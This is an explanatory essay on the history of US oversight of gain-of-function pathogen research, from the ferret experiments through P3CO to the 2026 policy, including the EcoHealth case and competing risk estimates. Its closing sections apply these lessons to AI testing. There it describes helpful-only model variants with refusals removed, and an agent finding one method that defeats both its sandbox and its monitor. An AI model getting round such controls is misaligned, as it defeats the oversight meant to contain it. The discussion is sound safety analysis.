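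A narrower rule for bird flu followed in February 2013, soon after the researchers ended their moratorium. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) describes a new HHS framework for proposals expected to produce bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. Before funding one, HHS would consider its benefits, its risks and the precautions it needed. The ferret experiments had not gone through this kind of review.

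The 2012 policy had put the duty on funding agencies. A second DURC policy, issued on September 24, 2014, extended it to universities and other research institutions. Researchers had to tell their institution about work that might qualify. A committee there, called an institutional review entity, then had to assess the work and agree on precautions with the funder. Institutions had a year to set this up, according to NIH (2014). The government reasoned that researchers are often best placed to see how someone could misuse their work, which is probably true, although they also have the most to lose from a delay.

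These policies were fairly easy to apply because they depended on a list. An institution with none of the 15 agents had nothing to review. But the list left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so a project to make one of them more transmissible was not DURC under either policy.

### The CDC accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. The mistake potentially exposed many workers, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The following month, the CDC disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had shipped a sample of a milder bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and government researchers elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox.

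None of these laboratories had been trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, but the accidents mattered to the dispute. Defenders of the ferret experiments relied partly on the safety of high-security laboratories, and the CDC's were supposed to be among the best. In July 2014, the Cambridge Working Group, which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of their risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could do this work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

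The two sides' estimates of the risk were very far apart. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, started from past infections in other laboratories and estimated that each year of such work in a single laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier thought those records were of little use for judging his own laboratory. He replied that, given its precautions, an escape should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Few accidents of the relevant kind had ever happened, so neither side could settle the matter with data.

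On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. According to Relias Media's *Is It Safe?*, the decision followed several incidents, including the CDC's lapses with anthrax and bird flu. The pause was meant to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy, which took more than three years.

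### The Gryphon study

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to do the risk-benefit study, and the NSABB used the results to draft its recommendations. The study's final version, published in 2016, runs to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon modelled how accidents could let a virus out of a laboratory and how far an outbreak might spread. It also considered theft, deliberate misuse and the danger of published information, and it interviewed researchers about the benefits.

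The firm could not find enough data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. It therefore compared the risk from modified viruses with the risk from natural ones handled in the same kind of laboratory. By this measure, only some of the modifications under discussion would add much risk, including making a coronavirus more transmissible and helping an influenza virus evade existing immunity.

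Relative risks were useful for deciding which experiments needed the closest review, but they can't show whether an experiment is worth doing. A modification that makes a pandemic ten times as likely could raise the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, which a funder might accept for an important result, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, which hardly any result would justify. Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about the original chance, and the study didn't resolve their disagreement.

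The NSABB published its recommendations in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify the risks. It recommended that people from several disciplines review research in the risky subset before it was funded. It also wanted oversight of all such research in the United States, whoever paid for it.

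### From recommendation to P3CO

On January 9, 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned much of this into advice for federal agencies. Its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* introduced the name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. The guidance was not binding, but an agency that set up a suitable review could lift its own funding pause.

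HHS did so in December 2017 with the HHS *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which also replaced the bird flu rule of 2013. NIH then ended its pause. Projects that had been on hold did not restart automatically. As ASPR's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* explains, they had to go through the new review first. (ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of HHS that coordinates its biosafety policy.)

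P3CO replaced the list of named agents with a definition. A *potential pandemic pathogen* is one that is likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and to be highly virulent. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

To meet the definition, a pathogen must both spread easily and cause serious illness. The starting pathogen may be fairly harmless, because the definition applies to the one the researchers are likely to end up with. HHS excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, and changes made during surveillance or vaccine production, such as developing a strain that grows quickly enough to manufacture.

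### How a P3CO review worked

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review at the agency that might fund it, usually one of NIH's institutes. If the reviewers thought the science was good and the agency was considering funding it, agency staff had to decide whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). If so, they had to refer it to HHS. Researchers had no formal part in this decision, and HHS reviewed only what the agency sent.

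HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". GAO pointed out in 2023 that agencies could therefore interpret the phrase differently, and that HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should review. One official might refer a project with a 5% chance of producing an ePPP, while another might refer only projects that aimed to make one. Much of the later argument over work by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, and Boston University was about whether the work could be reasonably anticipated to produce an ePPP.

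When HHS received a referral, it convened a review group. Its members were to cover scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, the availability of drugs and vaccines, law, ethics, public health preparedness, biodefence, the rules on dangerous agents and public health policy. The group also included the funding agency's point of view. OSTP had encouraged departments to place the review in an office that did not report to the head of the funding agency, to reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest.

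The group examined an analysis of the project's risks and benefits, along with a plan for reducing the risks, and judged the proposal by eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
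5. The researcher and institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion, which seems to require the pathogen to be dangerous, was meant to rule out creating a threat that would never arise otherwise. Researchers had to show that their work could help people prepare for something that might really happen. Defenders of the H5N1 experiments usually argued that the work did this, but critics disputed it because a change that works in a laboratory may not be the one that evolves in nature.

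Under the fourth criterion, a safer experiment counted as an alternative only if it was "equally efficacious", so a method that would answer most of the question at far less risk did not by itself block the proposal. Reviewers could still object under the third criterion that the extra knowledge didn't justify the extra danger. But HHS gave them no scale for comparing the two, and after the Gryphon study it would have been hard to produce one.

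HHS told the group to take extra care with projects that were likely to have any of the seven effects from the DURC policies. The group could recommend that a project was acceptable for funding, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers changed certain experiments or took further precautions. It could also make some other recommendation. It was supposed to give a negative recommendation to any project that failed one or more of the eight criteria.

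The precautions could include better containment, a check on whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the new pathogen, or a plan for when and how to publish. OSTP also suggested regular reviews of the results. If none of this reduced the risk enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their publications, classify the project or withhold funding.

The funding agency made the final decision. It had to consider the group's recommendation but did not have to follow it. If the agency funded the project, it wrote the precautions into the terms of the award, checked that the researchers followed them, and reported the decision to HHS and OSTP. The agency that wanted to support the research therefore controlled both the referral and the final decision. HHS had real influence between those two steps, but only over projects the agency referred to it.

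### Who was outside the review

P3CO applied only to federally funded research. A company or privately funded institute in the United States could make an ePPP without P3CO review, and so could a foreign laboratory with no American grant. The NSABB had asked for oversight regardless of funding source. OSTP promised only to consider this after it had evaluated the new system.

Some rules covered private research. The DURC policy of 2014 applied to all research on 15 listed agents at any institution that received federal money for life sciences, including projects funded from other sources. The Federal Select Agent Program, which has the force of law, regulates everyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. But it also applies only to listed agents, and new pathogens are hard to add during an emergency. HHS officials told GAO that listing the virus that causes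 COVID-19 would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for no more than 60 days.

Very few rules applied outside that programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. Nearly all the rules described here were grant conditions, so they did not bind anyone working without a grant.

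### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

By 2024, a researcher working on a dangerous virus might have to comply with two separate systems, one for DURC and one for ePPPs. In May of that year, OSTP issued a policy to merge them, though it still distinguished two categories of research. Category 1 was DURC, and Category 2 was research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", a new name for roughly what P3CO had covered.

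The policy would also have greatly lengthened the list of agents subject to DURC oversight. NIH said the list would cover every agent and toxin in the Select Agent Program, all agents in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most of those in the second highest. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, which gave institutions that received federal money a year to prepare.

On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It required OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and to have agencies suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes.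 These outcomes were again nearly the same as those of 2012. The order also called for agencies to end the funding for work in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries with inadequate oversight.

The order also increased the penalties for breaking the rules. It required future grants and contracts to state that compliance was material to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that lied about complying could face a fraud claim. An institution that broke the rules could lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

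Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped taking new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). On June 18, a second *Implementation Update* (2025), on terminating and suspending such research, announced that NIH would grant no exceptions. It also gave everyone with NIH support until June 30 to check their own work for projects that met the definition. Institutions that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy now had to apply a different policy's definition without a review system to support it.

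### The policy of July 2026

The replacement was due in early September 2025, but the U.S. government issued it more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes the 2024 policy, both DURC policies and the 2017 guidance behind P3CO. It starts from the position that some experiments should never be done, whereas P3CO reviews considered whether a dangerous experiment's benefits justified its risks.

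| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a review concludes that it is not |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

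Dangerous gain-of-function research now means work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The definition does not list specific agents, and it covers consequences for farming, the economy and the environment as well as public health. It also includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Designing an organism purely on a computer is not banned unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern.

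Under P3CO, a panel could have approved federal money for an experiment like Fouchier's if it met all eight criteria. The new policy would almost certainly ban an experiment meant to make H5N1 spread between mammals. It leaves a little room in a footnote, under which reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to drugs and vaccines against its possible harm.

The line between banned research and research that needs review is hard to draw. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review of work that "could potentially" have one. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would generally expect a non-trivial likelihood of it. This is more guidance than HHS ever gave on "reasonably anticipated". But the policy doesn't define "substantial", the word that separates a project the government may fund from one it may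 not. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* seems too favorable in describing the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones.

The researcher must first declare in writing whether the proposed work meets either definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might qualify, the researcher and a local committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they then write a full assessment, which the agency passes to a single national board. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work.

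The plan for reducing risks must now show how researchers will avoid making an enhanced pathogen, whereas a P3CO plan described how to work with one safely. If the work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researchers must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

The policy calls the national board an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials. Its advice still goes to the agency that would pay for the work. Unlike the HHS group, the board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work did not qualify each year, so it can look for projects that nobody referred.

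Privately funded research remains mostly outside the policy. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must report each year any privately funded projects that meet either definition. The government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks but does not require it, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any new laws needed. The 2026 policy acknowledges that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and leaves a working group to consider the options.

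Microbiologists have objected to how much the ban could cover. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather see investment in safe facilities and training, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. How well the objection holds will depend on how the board interprets "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". For example, a routine study of how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic could fit one of the seven outcomes, and only the second phrase would exclude it from the ban.

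### What is in force in December 2026

The July 2026 policy now governs this research, but it keeps the suspension ordered in 2025 in place until agencies issue their own guidance and the national board exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, confirmed that all projects already flagged as possible dangerous gain-of-function research would stay on hold until NIH set its own requirements. They were still on hold in September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

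The deadline for setting up the board was October 18, and agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. The suspension doesn't end automatically on those dates, and the replacement policy came out long after its deadline. Universities and other institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their review committees and write their procedures. Until an institution does both, it can't send a funding agency any proposal that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research.

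## What the pathogen reviews caught and what they missed

The P3CO panel reviewed four projects in about seven years. It asked for changes to two of them, and the funder left out the most dangerous parts of the other two. That is a fairly good record for the projects the panel reviewed, but the best-known disputes of the period were about work that never reached it.

### The four projects

According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, two of the four were influenza projects that NIH had first funded in 2013. One studied how H7N9 bird flu might evolve to spread through the air, and the other studied how bird flu viruses pass between mammals. When the funding pause began in October 2014, the researchers had to spend the money on safer work. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind, referred both projects to the panel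 in 2018. The panel agreed that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well, and recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019. GAO later checked the awards and found that NIAID had added terms, including extra reporting, that matched the panel's advice.

The third project, referred in 2019, was part of a network of influenza research centres. ASPR writes that the panel found the ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed, and that NIAID funded only the rest. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel was willing to accept the project with more precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that avoided ePPPs. In both accounts, the ePPP work got no funding. They differ on whether the panel rejected it, and outsiders can't check because the panel's advice is confidential.

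The panel also rejected the ePPP parts of the fourth project, referred in 2024, and NIAID funded none of it.

### Why so few projects reached the panel

Four is far fewer than the 21 projects that NIH had identified as containing experiments covered by the 2014 pause. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on agents covered by the dual-use policies. Most work on a dangerous agent does not make it more dangerous, so these figures don't show that the panel missed hundreds of projects.

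The number was low partly because a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to count. In a 2023 draft report, the NSABB warned that this definition could lead reviewers to overlook some research and proposed including pathogens that were only moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

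HHS had also left the phrase "reasonably anticipated" undefined. One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance for applying them, in which it instructed staff to err on the side of inclusion. In January 2023, GAO asked HHS to set a standard, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It still had not set one by December 2025.

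Some researchers may also have dropped risky experiments before the panel could see them. When NIAID's internal committee decided that a proposal needed the panel's review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, remove the experiments that required it, or submit a new proposal. Many people would remove an experiment to avoid a long delay, and the policy would then have prevented dangerous work without adding to the count of reviews. NIH has not published how often this happened, so the low count could mean that the policy deterred people, that the definition was too narrow, or that NIAID referred too few proposals.

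### The funder's role and the secret panel

NIAID decided which of its own projects to refer for review and whether to fund them afterwards. HHS officials told GAO that the funding decision stayed with NIAID because the National Security Council had decided, while the White House was drafting the 2017 guidance, that only the agency awarding a grant could set its conditions.

GAO judged this arrangement by five standards that it also uses for nuclear safety, and found shortcomings in only two, transparency and the ability to review all the relevant research. A programme officer at NIAID flagged proposals and a committee then considered them, but the committee consisted of NIAID's own staff and leaders. NIAID refused to fund parts of two projects, which shows that a funder can turn down work it has an interest in, but we can't tell from this how NIAID handled the doubtful cases it chose not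 to refer.

HHS kept the panel's membership secret and did not publish the members' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. As a result, GAO could not assess whether the panel had enough expertise. The chair said that secrecy protected the members, and HHS officials reported that staff had faced threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but a weak one to withhold the members' fields of expertise or a general account of how they reached decisions. HHS also wanted to protect researchers' unpublished ideas, but NIH has the same concern in ordinary grant reviews and still publishes its scoring rules and the criteria for choosing reviewers.

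### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

In 2014, NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The work included making chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses.

NIAID noticed the possible danger. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) reports that in May 2016 NIAID asked whether the experiments fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were very unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop if any of them grew much better than expected. NIAID accepted this and made the offer to stop a condition of the grant. In 2018, after the P3CO framework had replaced the pause, NIAID reviewed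 the grant again and decided not to refer it for further review. NIH officials told GAO that nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans, so they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. By 2018, however, researchers had found that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells in the laboratory.

The 2018 terms required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times (one log) better than the natural strain. The rule was sensible in some ways. Nobody knew how transmissible or virulent the new viruses would be in people, so NIAID used growth, which a laboratory could measure, as a signal for further review.

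The reporting failed. EcoHealth's progress report for the year ending in May 2019 was due that September. EcoHealth started it online in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 2021, after NIH asked for it. HHS policy required NIH to ask within 30 days of the deadline, but NIH took almost two years. When NIH read the report, it concluded that a virus in an experiment at the Wuhan institute had exceeded the limit.

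EcoHealth disputes this. It says the virus did not show enhanced growth, and that EcoHealth had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH could not tell whether the two experiments were the same. The inspector general did not judge the science, but agreed with NIH that a yearly progress report is not immediate notice. However, NIH had never defined "immediate" or explained how EcoHealth should give notice.

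EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute, which had cooperated for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. In April 2020, NIH tried to end the grant for a reason that the regulations did not allow, and it did not mention EcoHealth's right to appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant in July, then suspended it. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in 2024 and, in January 2025, barred it from receiving more for five years.

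The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. NIH does not believe that either experiment was connected with the virus that caused the pandemic. None of the literature GAO reviewed for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research. One of the eight experts it interviewed thought the evidence put a research origin for COVID-19 beyond reasonable doubt, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. The EcoHealth case does not settle the question, but it shows that NIH lacked a report it should have had before the pandemic, and that by the time it asked for the underlying records, it had no practical way to get them.

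### Boston University's chimera

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a chimera of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto an early strain from 2020. In mice bred to be vulnerable to the virus, the chimera killed 80%, the early strain killed all, and Omicron killed none.

People disagreed about whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous. The university said that the chimera was less deadly than the early strain, while critics said that it was far more deadly than Omicron, the variant then spreading around the world. Both claims were true in mice, but the rules did not say which virus was the proper comparison.

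The university said that it had paid for the experiment itself and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved it. NIAID, which had funded some of the team's other work, first learned of the chimera from press reports. The Federal Select Agent Program did not apply either. In April 2021, an institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. That November, the CDC added to its list any chimera that combined the virus with parts of the original SARS virus. Boston University's chimera was not on the list because, according to GAO, it used two strains of the COVID-19 virus and no material from the original SARS virus. The CDC had acted quickly because an institution told it about a planned experiment, but the new entry covered little beyond that kind of experiment.

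### The end of DEEP VZN

Critics had more success stopping DEEP VZN, a virus-hunting programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced in October 2021. USAID planned to spend about $125 million over five years to find unknown viruses in wildlife and identify those that might infect people. Supporters hoped this would give countries an early warning. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued that a public list of viruses likely to cause a pandemic would also help anyone who could build a virus from its genetic sequence. Others worried that people collecting samples might get infected. USAID ended the programme in 2023.

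P3CO excluded natural pathogens and surveillance, so it would not have covered the programme's collecting of pathogens. USAID ended the programme after criticism from scientists, officials and members of Congress, not because of a formal review. This is still one of the clearer successes for security critics, because the programme had not yet produced most of the information that worried them. It is impossible to know whether USAID also lost a useful warning system.

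### What broad rules cost

Many virologists thought the rules stopped useful work that posed little risk. The 2014 pause initially covered attempts to develop mice that could catch MERS, which researchers wanted for testing treatments, and NIH had to grant exceptions. The pause held up the two influenza projects from 2013 for about four years before the panel approved them with changes. That delay is a real drawback, although some of it occurred because the government was slow to write a policy, not because of the review itself.

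Definitions cause much of the trouble. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* calls for a more precise account of which experiments raise safety concerns. Under a broad definition, for example, GAO's 2026 report counted research on self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, including one against Ebola, as "gain-of-function research of concern", even though the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to spread to humans. The vaccines carried other risks, but a rule against making Ebola more contagious would not need to cover this research.

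The value of the lost research is harder to judge. Seven of GAO's eight experts said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. A funder could reasonably conclude that most of the work was useful to science but that its value in a pandemic was unproven.

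### From 1.4 million deaths to one escape in 33 billion years

Published estimates of the risk are very far apart, which makes the benefits matter more to the decision. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) started with infections reported in American laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Four occurred at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak to get their estimate of a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

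They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes their result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that range multiply a death toll by 0.1%, the highest estimated probability. Using the lowest probability would reduce the lower end to 200. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of them without a pandemic.

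Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same infection data but calculated the risk per person instead of per laboratory. About 70,000 person-years of work had produced no reported infections with a virus, so he estimated the rate at below 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He then lowered it to account for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. Staff there handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, work in pairs with animals, receive a vaccine matched to the strain, and take antiviral drugs after a possible exposure. With these adjustments, he expected less than one infection in a million years among the laboratory's ten workers.

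He also lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread. Vaccinated and treated workers should release less virus, quarantine should limit their contacts, and a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well between people. His combined estimate was less than one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years. Even if every such escape killed 1.4 billion people, the average would be about one death every 24 years, compared with as many as 1.4 million a year in the earlier estimate.

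The upper ends of the two probability ranges differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where the difference comes from, and its last column gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's replies in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, not the average of about 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | People with permission to enter may spend very different amounts of time inside |
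| No recorded infection involved a virus, so count fewer than one, not four | 4 | The sample is small, many infections go unreported, and viral infections have occurred in other countries |
| Better equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Past infection rates already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Past rates already include treatment, and someone has to notice the exposure |
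| Infected workers release less virus | 100 | The reduction is probably 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus spreads less well between people | 2 | This weakens the reason for doing the experiment |

Fouchier's estimate includes three round factors, 10, 100 and 100, which together lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, the estimate would be one escape in about 330,000 years. The factor of 10 is for his laboratory's equipment and training. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how much these reduced the risk, and regarded 10 as conservative. He cited several studies for the factor of 100 for reduced release of virus. For the factor of 100 for quarantine, he reasoned that a worker at home would meet at most one person, compared with about 100 contacts over five ordinary days.

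A larger problem is that the safeguards work only while the virus stays inside the laboratory. In all three CDC accidents that Lipsitch and Inglesby discuss, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to use airtight cabinets or begin a quarantine. Suppose that such a mistake infected someone outside Fouchier's laboratory once in 10,000 years, and that the infection had a 5% chance of spreading. Such mistakes alone would cause an outbreak every 200,000 years on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why no amount of extra protection inside the laboratory could justify a figure of 33 billion years.

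The higher estimate has weaknesses too. It rests on four infections, none of them with a virus, and applies an average rate to a laboratory that was probably much safer than average. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 infections reported across all containment levels in those years led to a death or to another infection. But the absence of viral infections is less reassuring than Fouchier suggests. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

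*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes a third estimate from the Gryphon study, although Gryphon put more weight on relative risks. The estimate is a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this research would cause a pandemic, for the whole United States rather than a single laboratory. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but far higher than Fouchier's. Fouchier was right that particular precautions should count, but his result depends on the assumption that they almost never fail together.

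Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that researchers who lower their estimate of the risk because ferret results may not apply to humans must lower their estimate of the benefit too. If only a quarter of the viruses made in ferrets were dangerous to people, the expected harm would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the results to identify dangerous natural viruses would be wrong three times out of four.

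### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels it introduced in 2023 on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It adopted the idea that protections should become stricter as the danger increases, which applies to models about as well as it does to viruses.

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for harm. Whether a request is dangerous often depends on who is asking and why, which the model can't determine. If they are right, it is a mistake to regulate a model as though the danger were inside it, as it is in a virus. Their argument works well for hacking, where attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, but less well for detailed help with making a pandemic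 virus, which very few people need for a good reason.

The comparison with gain-of-function research is weakest when it comes to creating something new. Fouchier's virus may never have existed before he made it, so refusing to fund the experiment could have prevented it from existing. The Llama experiments showed that a helpful-only model mostly exposes abilities the ordinary model already has, so a company that decides not to make one still has to guard the ordinary weights. Training a more capable model is the closer equivalent of a gain-of-function experiment.

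Some tests, however, add an ability. Testers might train a model further on specialist virology, or connect it to new laboratory software, to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. The result could be more dangerous than anything the company had before. Adding abilities resembles the ferret experiments more than removing refusals does, and a review should treat it separately from removing refusals even when both produce a "variant for testing".

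Copying makes models harder to control than most pathogens. Someone who steals a virus sample needs the skill and equipment to keep it alive. A thief can copy a model's weights exactly over a network and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. However, the stolen file does nothing until someone runs it, while an escaped virus can spread without anyone's help. The main danger from a stolen model is therefore deliberate misuse, which is even harder to estimate than the risk of laboratory accidents. *Gain-of-Function Research* calls such estimates difficult or perhaps impossible to make with confidence. Any precise yearly probability of disaster from a helpful-only model would rest on less data than Fouchier had.

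Unlike a virus, a model used as an agent can also choose its own actions during a test. If it is told to break into a computer, it may try every connection it can find, including one the testers forgot to close. This makes it unsafe to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in a hundred runs, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 runs. But a capable model may find a single method that defeats both, and then they could fail together in close to one run in a hundred.

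The benefits of testing are usually easier to defend for AI models than for pathogens. Influenza researchers had to argue that a change seen in ferrets might appear in nature. An AI company plans to release the model it is testing, or a similar one, and can use the result within weeks. But the company still needs reason to think that its test results apply to the product. If it thinks its helpful-only variant behaves too strangely for the results to reveal much about the product, it can't also use that variant's low scores as evidence that the product is safe.

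### What AI companies can take from the record

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Second World War. They argued that scientists should put lives at risk in an experiment only if its benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them. This standard works at least as well for AI models, because the safer methods, such as turning off only the filters, are often easy to use.

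The Boston University dispute shows why testers should choose the comparison before they see the result. A helpful-only model might be no more capable than the company's own product, but far more useful to a criminal than anything available for download. By citing only the first comparison, someone seeking approval could truthfully say that the model added nothing new. The relevant comparison is with what a thief could already get if the decision is about theft, and with the same model behind its usual safeguards if the decision is about release.

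EcoHealth's tenfold limit is worth copying, with a proper deadline. Testers often can't say in advance what would make a model too dangerous, but they can choose a measurable warning sign, such as completing an attack that earlier models could not. An agreement with an outside evaluator could name the person to call and set how many hours the evaluator has to call them. It should also give the company access to the evaluator's logs from the start, because the evaluator may be least willing to share them after something goes wrong.

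In the CDC accidents, staff followed the rules for harmless material because they thought the material was harmless. An AI company could make the same mistake by copying a helpful-only model into an ordinary research folder under an unclear name, or by leaving filters off for people who don't know they are off. The contractors who misused an access key in 2026 reached models that were already running without some of Anthropic's strongest protections, so they did not have to defeat those protections. Before adding protections to its most secure system, a company should find out where else its models are running without safeguards.

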